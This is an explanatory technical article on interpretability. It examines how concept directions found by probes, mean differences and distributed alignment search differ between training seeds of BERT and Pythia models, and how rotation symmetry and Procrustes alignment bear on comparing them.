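# How causally active directions vary between training seeds of the same language model

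## Background: training seeds, causal directions and the models released to study them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text or fill a gap in it. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many batches of text, which arrive in random order. A random number generator sets the initial weights and the batch order, and a number called the training seed determines the generator's output. Two runs with the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds end with different weights, although the two models score about equally well on most tests.

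Researchers often report that moving a language model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an output) along a particular direction changes some behaviour in a predictable way. Usually they have examined only one trained model. In a second run that differs only in its seed, the same direction might have the same effect. It is also possible that a different direction has that effect, that several directions produce it only together, or that the behaviour itself is weaker. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem as a gap between an artifact, which is the particular model someone trained, and the procedure that produced it. A finding about one model applies to the procedure only if it also holds for models trained with other seeds.

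### What a seed sets

The seed determines the initial weights, which are small random numbers, and the order of the training examples. For BERT, the 2018 Google model that much of this research uses, the initial weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, cut off at the tails. If training uses dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero at each step, the seed also determines which ones. The architecture, text corpus, learning rate, batch size and number of steps are the same for every seed.

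Changing the "data order" can change the training sequences themselves as well as their order. The training code for *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. Two seeds therefore produce different sequences, with different documents side by side, and van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition".

Other random choices come after pretraining. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a specific task) uses another seed, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that both initial weights and data order contribute to the differences between fine-tuned copies of BERT. Some methods for finding directions also start from a random guess, so they can return different answers for the same model. An experiment has to separate both of these sources of variation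 from the effect of the pretraining seed.

### Finding a direction

Pythia and BERT are both transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token (a word or piece of a word) the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After layer $\ell$ it equals

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k \le \ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $e$ is the token's input embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention heads and of the feed-forward block (MLP) in layer $k$. BERT also rescales the vector after each addition, so for BERT the plain sum is only approximate. In BERT-base, $h$ has 768 entries. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in this space, and the coordinate of an activation along it is the single number $v^\top h$.

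The cheapest way to find a direction for a concept is to average. Take texts that have the concept (true statements, say) and texts that lack it, and subtract the mean activations:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that it underlies several well-known results, including the "refusal direction" that controls whether a chat model declines a request.

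A linear probe is a small model that predicts the concept from the activation. It computes $\hat f = w^\top h + b$, and for a numerical target $f$ the usual fit minimises

$$\sum_i (w^\top h_i + b - f_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

This is ordinary least squares when $\lambda = 0$ and ridge regression, which penalises large weights, when $\lambda > 0$. The direction is $w$ divided by its length. For yes-or-no concepts, researchers more often fit a logistic classifier, but the idea is the same. A concept is decodable if some probe predicts it well. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label, so high accuracy can mislead even as a measure of decodability. The standard check is a control task with random labels.

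Sadeghi and Becker write the probe and the mean difference as members of one family, $w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ measures how widely activations spread within each class. A large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, while a small $\lambda$ gives a discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

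One probe rarely exhausts the information about a concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, trains a linear classifier with weights $w_0$, deletes that direction from every activation, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing. For a binary concept each deletion is the projection

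$$P_i = I - \frac{w_i w_i^\top}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}, \qquad P = P_m \cdots P_1 P_0 .$$

Successive classifiers are orthogonal to one another, so INLP yields a subspace with one dimension per round. On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85% of the time, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use. Running many rounds may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing the direction between the two class means, in a single step, blocks linear classifiers about as well as INLP does and disturbs the rest of the space less.

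All of these methods look for information. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for effects. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the behaviour, with a named intermediate variable. DAS then learns a rotation $R$ of the activation space such that the first few rotated coordinates play the part of that variable. To test a candidate rotation, one runs the model on a base input and on a source input, and gives the base run the source's values on those coordinates:

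$$h' = R^\top\big(\Pi_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + \Pi_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

Here $\Pi_1$ keeps the chosen coordinates and $\Pi_0$ keeps the others. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, with the model's weights frozen, so that the output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction for the same swap. The share of swaps that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states explicitly that some of the coordinates that $\Pi_0$ keeps may not influence behaviour.

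Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs $x_1, x_2$ are 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only for (1, 1). Two hidden units $h_1, h_2$ hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and the network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. On the input (0, 1), the units are (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is "false". Replacing the first input with its value from the source (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying the hidden unit $h_1$ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". This fails because the first input is encoded along a direction that doesn't match any single hidden unit. If we instead rotate the hidden units back by 20°, copy the first rotated coordinate, and rotate forward again, the units become (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true".

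Because DAS optimises for effect, a high score needs to be checked against a control. Geiger and colleagues applied it to randomly initialised networks that performed at chance. It failed in small networks, but in very wide ones it found random structure that changed the output as desired. In the main experiments, they ran the search three times per setting on the same frozen network and reported the best result.

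### Changing an activation along a direction

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation while the model is running. For a single unit direction $v$ there are four common ones:

- Adding: $h' = h + \alpha v$, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses.
- Removing: $h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$, which sets the coordinate to zero.
- Reflecting: $h' = h - 2\,(v^\top (h - m))\,v$, which flips the coordinate to the other side of a midpoint $m$ between the classes.
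- Interchanging: $h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v$, which is the DAS swap with one coordinate.

Adding a direction $v$ can show that a push along it is enough to change the output. Any large push changes something, however, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at equal side effect, measured as the average shift in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. Removing a direction instead tests whether the model needs the information it carries. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning* describes how Elazar and colleagues did this by finding a feature's direction with a probe, deleting it, and recording how much performance changed.

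Reflection tests for a more specific effect than damage to the model's predictions. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) uses a method called AlterRep to replace BERT's representation of a word with a counterfactual version in which one linguistic feature has changed. The feature tested was whether the word lies inside a relative clause. After "the skater the officers love", the main verb has to agree with "skater", but a model that treats the verb as part of the relative clause should lean towards agreement with "officers". If changing the feature shifts the predictions as grammar requires, the model uses the feature grammatically. Interchange has the advantage of using a new coordinate that the model produces for some input, though its combination with the rest of the base activation may still be unusual.

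A direction is causally active if changing the model's activations along it alters the output in a predictable way. Several causally active directions together span a causally active subspace.

### Why a decodable direction can be inert

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and a concept $f$ equals +1 or −1. The first coordinate is $h_1 = 3f + e$, where $e$ is +1 or −1 at random. The second is $h_2 = 0.1f$, which is small but has no noise. The rest of the network outputs $h_1$ and does not use $h_2$.

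Least squares finds the probe $w = (0, 10)$, which has zero error and points entirely along the second coordinate. Interchanging that coordinate between an example with $f = -1$ and one with $f = +1$ doesn't change the output, while interchanging the first coordinate changes it by 6 on average. The difference of means is (6, 0.2), which is less than 2° from the first coordinate's axis. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 per example gives roughly (0.27, 0.018). This probe predicts worse (mean squared error 0.11), but an interchange along its direction changes the output by 5.99.

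In a second training run, the quiet coordinate might carry the opposite sign, $h_2 = -0.1f$, with everything else unchanged. The least-squares probe would then be (0, −10), exactly opposite to the first run's probe, even though the same mechanism produces the output in both runs. Comparisons between seeds should therefore include the effects of directions as well as the vectors themselves.

Real models show the same pattern. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a regression probe places on each principal direction of the activations:

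$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $z$ is the coordinate along that direction, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of examples. Even a direction unrelated to the target has some accidental covariance with it in a finite sample. Without a penalty, the resulting weight is typically of size $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, with $\sigma_f$ the standard deviation of the target, and this grows without limit as the direction gets quieter.

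They then probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, using 8,000 prompts, and swapped the probed coordinate between people to see whether the predicted decade changed to match. The least-squares probe had the lowest decoding error, 0.067 against 0.25 for the best ridge probe. But its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, whereas ridge reached 7.1 and DAS 6.4. The least-squares direction lay 85° from the DAS direction, and the ridge direction lay 26° from it. A test on fresh prompts would have exposed the bad probe on this model, but not on a small transformer that predicts a three-state random process. There, the least-squares probe also decoded held-out data about ten times better than ridge, yet steering with it did almost nothing. The theory covers only numerical targets, and even the best ridge direction gave only partial control.

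For yes-or-no concepts, the gap is smaller but persistent. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models, at ten depths each. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that steered it best, and directions closer to the mean difference steered better. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ablating the directions that the probe shared with the model's own computation flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equally large set weighted only by the probe and 1% for a random set.

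### The MultiBERTs and PolyPythias suites

Pretraining many copies of a model is expensive, so most work on seeds relies on two public collections. Sellam and colleagues at Google released the MultiBERTs in 2021. Van der Wal and colleagues released the PolyPythias in 2025 to extend Pythia, an open suite of models EleutherAI built to study training.

| | MultiBERTs | PolyPythias |
|---|---|---|
| Task in pretraining | Fill in masked words | Predict the next token |
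| Size | BERT-base: 12 layers, width 768 | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters |
| Runs | 25 | 10 per size, 50 in all |
| Text | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia | The Pile, about 300 billion tokens |
| Training | 2 million steps, 256 sequences each | 143,000 steps, 1,024 sequences each |
| Checkpoints | The final one for every run, 28 more for five runs | 154 for every run |
| What the seed changes | Initial weights and data order together | Initial weights and batch composition together |

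The extra MultiBERTs checkpoints come every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that, so there are none from the very beginning of training. PolyPythias has checkpoints at step 0, with the untrained initial weights, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. At each model size, one of the ten PolyPythias runs is the original Pythia model and the other nine are new.

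Both main sets of models vary the initial parameters and the data order together, so comparing models within either set cannot show which of the two changed a direction. PolyPythias also includes six additional runs at 160M parameters, while MultiBERTs has no such runs. Three of the six vary only the data order, and three vary only the initial parameters. They allow a first comparison of the two effects at one model size, but three runs of each kind are too few to estimate the spread well.

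Model size is also a limit. Researchers who compare ten seeds using open checkpoints do so on models of at most 410 million parameters, far smaller than the ones people use today. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with ten different seeds, but the checkpoints were not public.

### How much behaviour varies between seeds

Two models that behave differently must also differ internally, and this alone may make a direction's effects differ between them. The difference in behaviour between seeds therefore limits what we can conclude from an internal difference.

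On ordinary test questions, the pretraining seed makes little difference to a model's answers. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each MultiBERT several times and counted how often two models gave the same answer. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, models from different pretraining seeds agreed on 90.1% of examples, and models that shared a pretraining seed agreed on 93.6%. On examples from the HANS test set where the shortcuts models tend to learn from MNLI give the wrong answer, agreement fell to 81.9% between seeds and 88.3% within a seed, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

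Gender bias varied more. Sellam and colleagues trained classifiers on top of frozen MultiBERTs to decide which person a pronoun refers to, then tested them on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations. They scored bias as the correlation, across occupations, between a classifier's gender lean and the gender balance in US labour statistics. Accuracy hardly changed with the seed (62.6 ± 1.2%), but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

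Some of that spread comes from training the classifier rather than from pretraining. To separate the two sources, Sellam and colleagues averaged five classifiers per pretraining seed and obtained 0.45 ± 0.11 across seeds. Averages of five classifiers drawn at random from the whole pool varied by only ± 0.05. The two spreads should be about equal if the pretraining seed had no effect, so most of the variation between the per-seed averages comes from pretraining.

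The follow-up experiment used 25 classifiers for each of five seeds. Seed 1 scored 0.571 and seed 0 scored 0.368, a difference of 0.203 with p = 0.009 by the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that resamples both seeds and test examples. This pair was chosen from ten possible pairs after seed 1 had already stood out in the plot, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence. The spread over all 25 seeds is more reliable. A researcher who removes a "gender direction" from both models has more bias to remove in seed 1, so a larger effect there need not mean a better direction.

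Average accuracy is steadier in the PolyPythias. Van der Wal and colleagues examined the four tasks on which all model sizes beat chance. Only two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M parameters, were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both had sudden spikes in training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues also summarised each run's weights over time as a sequence of a few states, and these two runs departed from the usual sequence long before their scores dropped. A study of directions at 410M that includes these seeds mixes failed training with ordinary variation, so it should report results with and without them.

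Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. They suspect that all the models begin with the same wrong default answers, which probably explains the early peak. Gender-bias scores also varied widely in these runs, but they attribute this more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences between the models. That explanation fits the Winogender result less well, because repeated classifiers on the same encoder gave similar scores.

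Larger models also vary between seeds on some measures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average downstream-task scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, the same baseline models' scores spanned 1.6 points, enough to change the apparent effect of the study's extra training stage from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

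Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because two models can pick the same option with very different confidence. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared full next-token distributions. For a context $s$ and two runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p_\theta(x \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid s)}{p_{\theta'}(x \mid s)},$$

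which is zero when the two models give identical predictions, and averaged it over pairs of PolyPythias runs and 4,662 tokens of text.

The divergence fell, rose and then fell again during training. Until about step 16, the models all gave nearly uniform predictions and barely changed. By step 256 they had become much more alike, because each had learned how common every word is and little else. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, even though they all kept getting better at predicting text. After that they slowly came together again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. The five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints also show the last two phases, but their first saved step comes too late to show the earlier ones.

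Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of the ten seed pairs at 410M include the unstable seed 3. The divergence between stable runs of that size may well be lower than they report.

Agreement also varied by type of word, which the averages don't show. The models' predictions ended up close for frequent words and function words such as "the" or "of", but stayed further apart for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the fully trained models differed more than they had at initialisation. A direction that controls a choice among rare content words can therefore have different effects in two runs simply because the runs' predictions for those words already differed before the intervention.

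## Why the same direction has different coordinates in each run

Suppose two runs behave alike, and a researcher uses the same procedure to find a unit vector for the same concept in each, $v_A$ and $v_B$. A cosine $v_A^\top v_B$ near zero is almost uninformative, because the directions could be unrelated or could belong to two copies of the same mechanism in runs that use different coordinates for the residual stream. The training loss does not favor using the same coordinates in both runs.

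A stream with two entries is enough to show this. Let a token's embedding be $h = (2, 1)$. An MLP with one hidden unit reads the stream along (1, 0), replaces a negative result with zero, and adds the result to the stream along (0, 1). The model's output is the second entry of the resulting stream. The MLP reads 2, so the stream becomes (2, 3) and the output is 3.

Rotating every vector in the model anticlockwise by 90° sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. The embedding becomes (−1, 2). The MLP now reads along (0, 1) and writes along (−1, 0), and the output is the stream's coordinate along (−1, 0). The MLP again reads 2, the stream becomes (−3, 2), and the output is again 3. The rotated model gives the same output as the original on every input.

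The direction that the MLP reads is (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second, so the cosine between them is 0. In both models, adding one unit of the model's own direction before the MLP raises the output from 3 to 4. But adding (1, 0) at the same point in the second model gives (0, 2), which lowers the output from 3 to 2. Copying a direction unchanged from one model to another can therefore reverse its effect, even when both models compute the same function.

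### The rotation symmetry

The same trick works at any width. In most current language models, each block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result to the original:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,N(h)\big), \qquad N(h) = \sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream, $W_{\text{out}}$ writes to it, and $\sigma$ stands for everything in between, including attention to other tokens. Take any orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so that $Q^\top Q = I$) and set

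$$\tilde h = Qh, \qquad \tilde W_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}Q^\top, \qquad \tilde W_{\text{out}} = Q\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

A rotation doesn't change lengths, so $N(Qh) = Q\,N(h)$. The new block reads $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,N(h) = W_{\text{in}}N(h)$, as before, and writes $Q$ times its old output. If we also multiply the embeddings by $Q$ and undo the rotation in the output head, the stream is $Q$ times its old value at every layer and the predictions don't change. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this as a theorem and uses it to compress models. Because each layer adds to the same stream, the same $Q$ has to be used for the embeddings, all the layers and the output head, as *ARO* (2026) points out.

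In the rotated model, the direction $v$ becomes $Qv$. The activation's coordinate along it does not change, since $(Qv)^\top(Qh) = v^\top h$, and adding, removing, reflecting or interchanging it has the same effect as before. The cosine between the old and new vectors is $v^\top Q v$, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotational symmetry on a trained model with 200 million parameters and a normalisation compatible with rotation. The model's test loss was about 3.02 nats, and random rotations changed it far less than a new training seed would.

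### The cosine expected by chance

If the coordinates of two runs are unrelated, $Q$ is a random rotation and $Qv$ is equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. If we choose axes so that a fixed vector lies along the first one, the cosine between $Qv$ and that vector is the first entry of $Qv$. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.044 for Pythia-70m ($d = 512$) and 0.036 for BERT-base ($d = 768$). About 95% of chance cosines lie within ±0.087 for Pythia-70m and ±0.071 for BERT-base.

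A high cosine would mean that something ties the two runs' coordinates together, such as shared initial weights or a copied embedding matrix. At $d = 512$, a cosine of 0.5 is more than 11 standard deviations from zero for independent random directions.

### What normalisation allows

Real normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation mixes coordinates with different gains, so the argument above holds only after we fold the gains into the weights, replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and setting every gain to 1. *QuaRot* (2024) does this before rotating a model. Folding doesn't change the model's function or the stream's activations, so a researcher who only compares activations can skip it.

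If the gains stay where they are, the only orthogonal changes of coordinates left in models that normalise by length alone (RMSNorm) are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs (Sweeney, 2026, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*). Coordinates whose gains match each other in every layer are an exception, but Sweeney found no such pair in five public checkpoints.

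Pythia uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. This deletes the component along the all-ones vector before any block receives it, so changing that component has no effect on the output. A permitted rotation must therefore leave the all-ones vector in place, up to sign. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) gives a formula for the number of free parameters in the remaining rotations, which at $d = 512$ is 130,305, compared with 130,816 for all rotations. Ashkboos and colleagues show that every rotation is allowed if the mean is instead subtracted from what each block writes.

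BERT is different because it normalises the stream itself:

$$h \leftarrow \gamma \odot N_c\big(h + f(h)\big) + \beta,$$

where $N_c$ subtracts the mean and rescales, $f$ is the block, and $\beta$ is a learned offset. The gains now also affect the part of the stream that bypasses the next block. Folding them into the next block's reading weights doesn't help with that part. A rotated BERT would need the full matrix $Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,Q^\top$ on the bypass, and the architecture has no place for one. A general rotation is therefore an exact symmetry of BERT only if the gains within each layer are equal, and an approximate one if they are similar.

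Reordering the coordinates still leaves the model's function unchanged. When Sweeney randomly reordered BERT-base's coordinates, its outputs changed by about 0.00002, which is rounding error. Flipping the sign of each coordinate independently in GPT-2, which also uses LayerNorm, changed the outputs by more than 100.

### Coordinates that the optimiser favours

Rotating the coordinates leaves the loss unchanged but might change training. Under plain gradient descent, if we rotate the starting weights, every later step rotates with them. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. Computing this estimate involves squaring each entry of the gradient, and the result depends on whether we rotate before or after squaring. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that Adam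 treats two starting points alike only if they differ by a signed permutation.

Singh tested this with pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing the same function, but one had the queries and keys inside each attention head rotated relative to the other. Under gradient descent the two stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end their query–key matrices differed by 56%. Singh rotated the heads and not the residual stream, but Adam's arithmetic is the same for both. Even two runs that began as exact rotations of each other would probably end as somewhat different functions.

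A favoured basis shows up in the residual stream as a few coordinates with extreme values. Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when there are outliers. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation vector would look normally distributed. In a 200-million-parameter model, the entries had far heavier tails, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. After a random rotation, the kurtosis of the same activations was almost exactly 3.

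Elhage and colleagues then removed the possible causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred coordinates left the outliers in place. When they separated the stream's coordinates from those in which the layers compute, outliers still appeared, but in the layers' shared coordinates rather than the stream's. That left Adam as the most likely cause. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. Excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) instead runs Adam in a rotated basis, which brings kurtosis close to 3 without hurting performance.

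Adam's training speed depends in some way on the coordinates it uses. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse after random rotations of the whole parameter space, although some structured rotations do no harm. Rotating only the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues did, may also be harmless.

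Coordinates can differ between seeds even when there is a favoured basis. An outlier may be in coordinate 40 in one run and in coordinate 310, with the opposite sign, in another. Because Adam favours a basis, the matrix connecting two seeds should still be closer to a signed permutation than a random rotation would be.

### The Procrustes rotation

To find that matrix, run both models on the same text and collect their activations as the rows of two matrices, $X_A$ and $X_B$, with the column means subtracted. The Procrustes rotation is the orthogonal matrix that brings one set as close as possible to the other:

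$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X_B R - X_A \rVert_F^2 .$$

The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on $R$, namely $-2\operatorname{tr}(R^\top X_B^\top X_A)$. If the singular value decomposition of $X_B^\top X_A$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the best choice is

$$R = UV^\top .$$

With this convention, a direction $v_A$ in the first model corresponds to $R\,v_A$ in the second, so the relevant cosine is $v_B^\top R\,v_A$. In the two-dimensional example, $R$ is the 90° rotation and this cosine is 1.

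### Nine Pythia seeds

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied the method to the nine new PolyPythias runs at 70M parameters. McCann used seed 1 as the reference, paired it with each of the other eight runs, and fitted a separate rotation for each pair at each of seven points in the stack, 56 in all. The paper also uses a much smaller model that learned to track nested brackets and is simple enough to analyse weight by weight. It has two layers, a width of 64 and 104,448 parameters.

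The first measurement was the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix. Since

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\operatorname{tr}R}$$

and the trace of a random rotation is usually within a few units of zero, two unrelated frames should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32.00$ apart. McCann's mean was 31.99, with the middle 80% of values between 31.94 and 32.03. For five independently initialised seeds of the bracket model, the distances were 10.80 to 11.25, compared with 11.31 for random rotations at that width.

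McCann also compared the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle, and their angles describe how far the matrix turns different planes. The 28,672 angles from the Pythia pairs had the same distribution as angles from simulated random rotations, and the cumulative curves differed by at most 0.0027. The nearest permutation to $R$ was 29.6 away, only about 7% closer than the identity.

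The first two results are both consistent with a permutation. A permutation that moves every coordinate has trace 0, so it is also 32.00 from the identity. If it moves all 512 coordinates in a single cycle, its eigenvalue angles are evenly spaced. The distance to the nearest permutation is therefore the test relevant to Adam, and it would be 0 if the seeds differed only in the order of their coordinates.

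McCann attributes all of the 7% improvement to choosing the best of a huge number of permutations, which does explain some of it. In a random rotation of this size, the largest entry of a column averages about 0.134, so no plain reordering could come closer than a distance of about 29.8. If sign flips are also allowed, the limit is about 29.6. McCann's figure is therefore at or slightly past the limit for a random rotation. A handful of coordinates could still match between runs, since ten perfect matches would shorten the distance by only about 0.3.

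Other evidence suggests that a few coordinates do match. Sweeney compared Qwen2-0.5B with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs, and found that only 28 of 896 coordinates had the same partner in three kinds of text. Ten of these 28 had partners with the opposite sign. Pushing those partners in opposite directions shifted the two models' outputs in similar ways (correlation 0.185), while pushing them in the same direction did not (−0.010). *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measures how much better native axes match than random ones in pairs of Pythia models that differ only in seed. Its title suggests that the axes are only partly arbitrary.

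Two checkpoints of the same run are much closer together than checkpoints from different seeds. McCann found a distance of 16.81 between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of seed 1 at layer 3. By the formula above, the average diagonal entry of $R$ is 0.72, compared with about 0.0006 between seeds. The Procrustes method can therefore detect a shared frame when there is one, and this run had settled much of its frame within the first 2% of training. However, this result comes from only one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

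### Whether a rotation is all that differs

McCann concludes that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation. $R$ looking random is weak evidence for this, because unrelated coordinate frames would make it look random even if the models differed in other ways. If we apply a random rotation to one model's residual stream, the fitted $R$ becomes a random rotation too, however well or badly the activations match afterwards. Even two matrices of independent noise would give a random-looking $R$. A better test is how much the activations still differ after the fit.

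A rotation fully accounts for the difference between the two models only if $X_A X_A^\top = X_B X_B^\top$, meaning that every pair of inputs has the same inner product in both. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that normalisation prevents a single model from stretching its stream freely, so the angles within that model are meaningful, but it doesn't make the angles match between independently trained models. For the angles to match, the models have to learn the same relations between concepts.

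The fit also poorly constrains directions along which activations vary little. It minimises squared error, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance counts for a hundredth as much, and where activations don't vary at all, any rotation fits equally well. This seems to happen at the input of the bracket model. McCann compared two checkpoints of one run there and found a distance of 10.4, close to the random value of 11.31, although a sparse autoencoder from one checkpoint reconstructed the other's activations well without rotation. The model has nine meaningful tokens and six positional dimensions, so at most 15 of the 64 dimensions vary at the input. If those 15 matched perfectly and the other 49 were arbitrary, the distance would be $\sqrt{98} \approx 9.9$. McCann instead attributes the distance to drift in the embeddings.

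*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found a similar pattern between models trained on different languages. A rotation matched English sentences to their French translations 98% of the time at layer 8, and what it failed to explain lay mostly outside the target model's main directions. This matters for causal directions because a direction can have low variance and still drive the output.

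Another gap is that the symmetry requires one rotation for the whole network, whereas McCann fitted one per layer. Seven unrelated rotations, one at each depth, would pass all three of McCann's tests, but no symmetry of the transformer would produce them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used a single matrix for the residual stream in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They rotated one of two independently trained GPT-2 models, matched its attention heads and MLP neurons to the other's, and averaged the weights in varying proportions. The loss of the averaged models rose little or not at all, which suggests that a common rotation captures something real. But a low-loss path between two models doesn't make them the same model. When McCann searched for the best alignment of weights in the bracket model, the largest error was still about 0.28, against a target of 0.001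 set in advance.

Direct evidence also suggests that a rotation doesn't explain all of the difference between runs. After the rotation, individual dictionary features in the Pythia seeds still had average correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 between runs. For the larger pair Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney found that a rotation explained 15% of the variance in held-out activations, while an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. Those two models differ in more than their seed, so the gap is probably smaller between Pythia seeds.

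### An invertible map between BERT seeds

In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed a looser relation between the 25 MultiBERTs. Under their Bijection Hypothesis, two models count as perfectly similar if some smooth, invertible map turns one model's representations into the other's. Such maps include all rotations and many nonlinear maps.

To look for a mapping between seeds, researchers averaged the token activations of each sentence and trained an invertible neural network to predict one seed's average from another's. Each layer leaves some entries of the vector unchanged and rescales and shifts the rest by amounts computed from the unchanged entries, so it can always be inverted. On held-out MNLI sentences, the distance between the predicted and actual averages was 0.046, compared with 0.102 for linear regression.

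Ren and colleagues also tested the effect on behaviour. They took two models with different seeds, fine-tuned on the same task, and replaced the second model's last-layer representation with a mapped version of the first's. On MNLI, where chance is about 33%, accuracy was 76% with the invertible network and 37% with linear regression. An ordinary neural network came closer to the target in distance (0.037) but reached only 30%, so closeness in activation space is a poor guide to whether the rest of the model can use the mapped representation.

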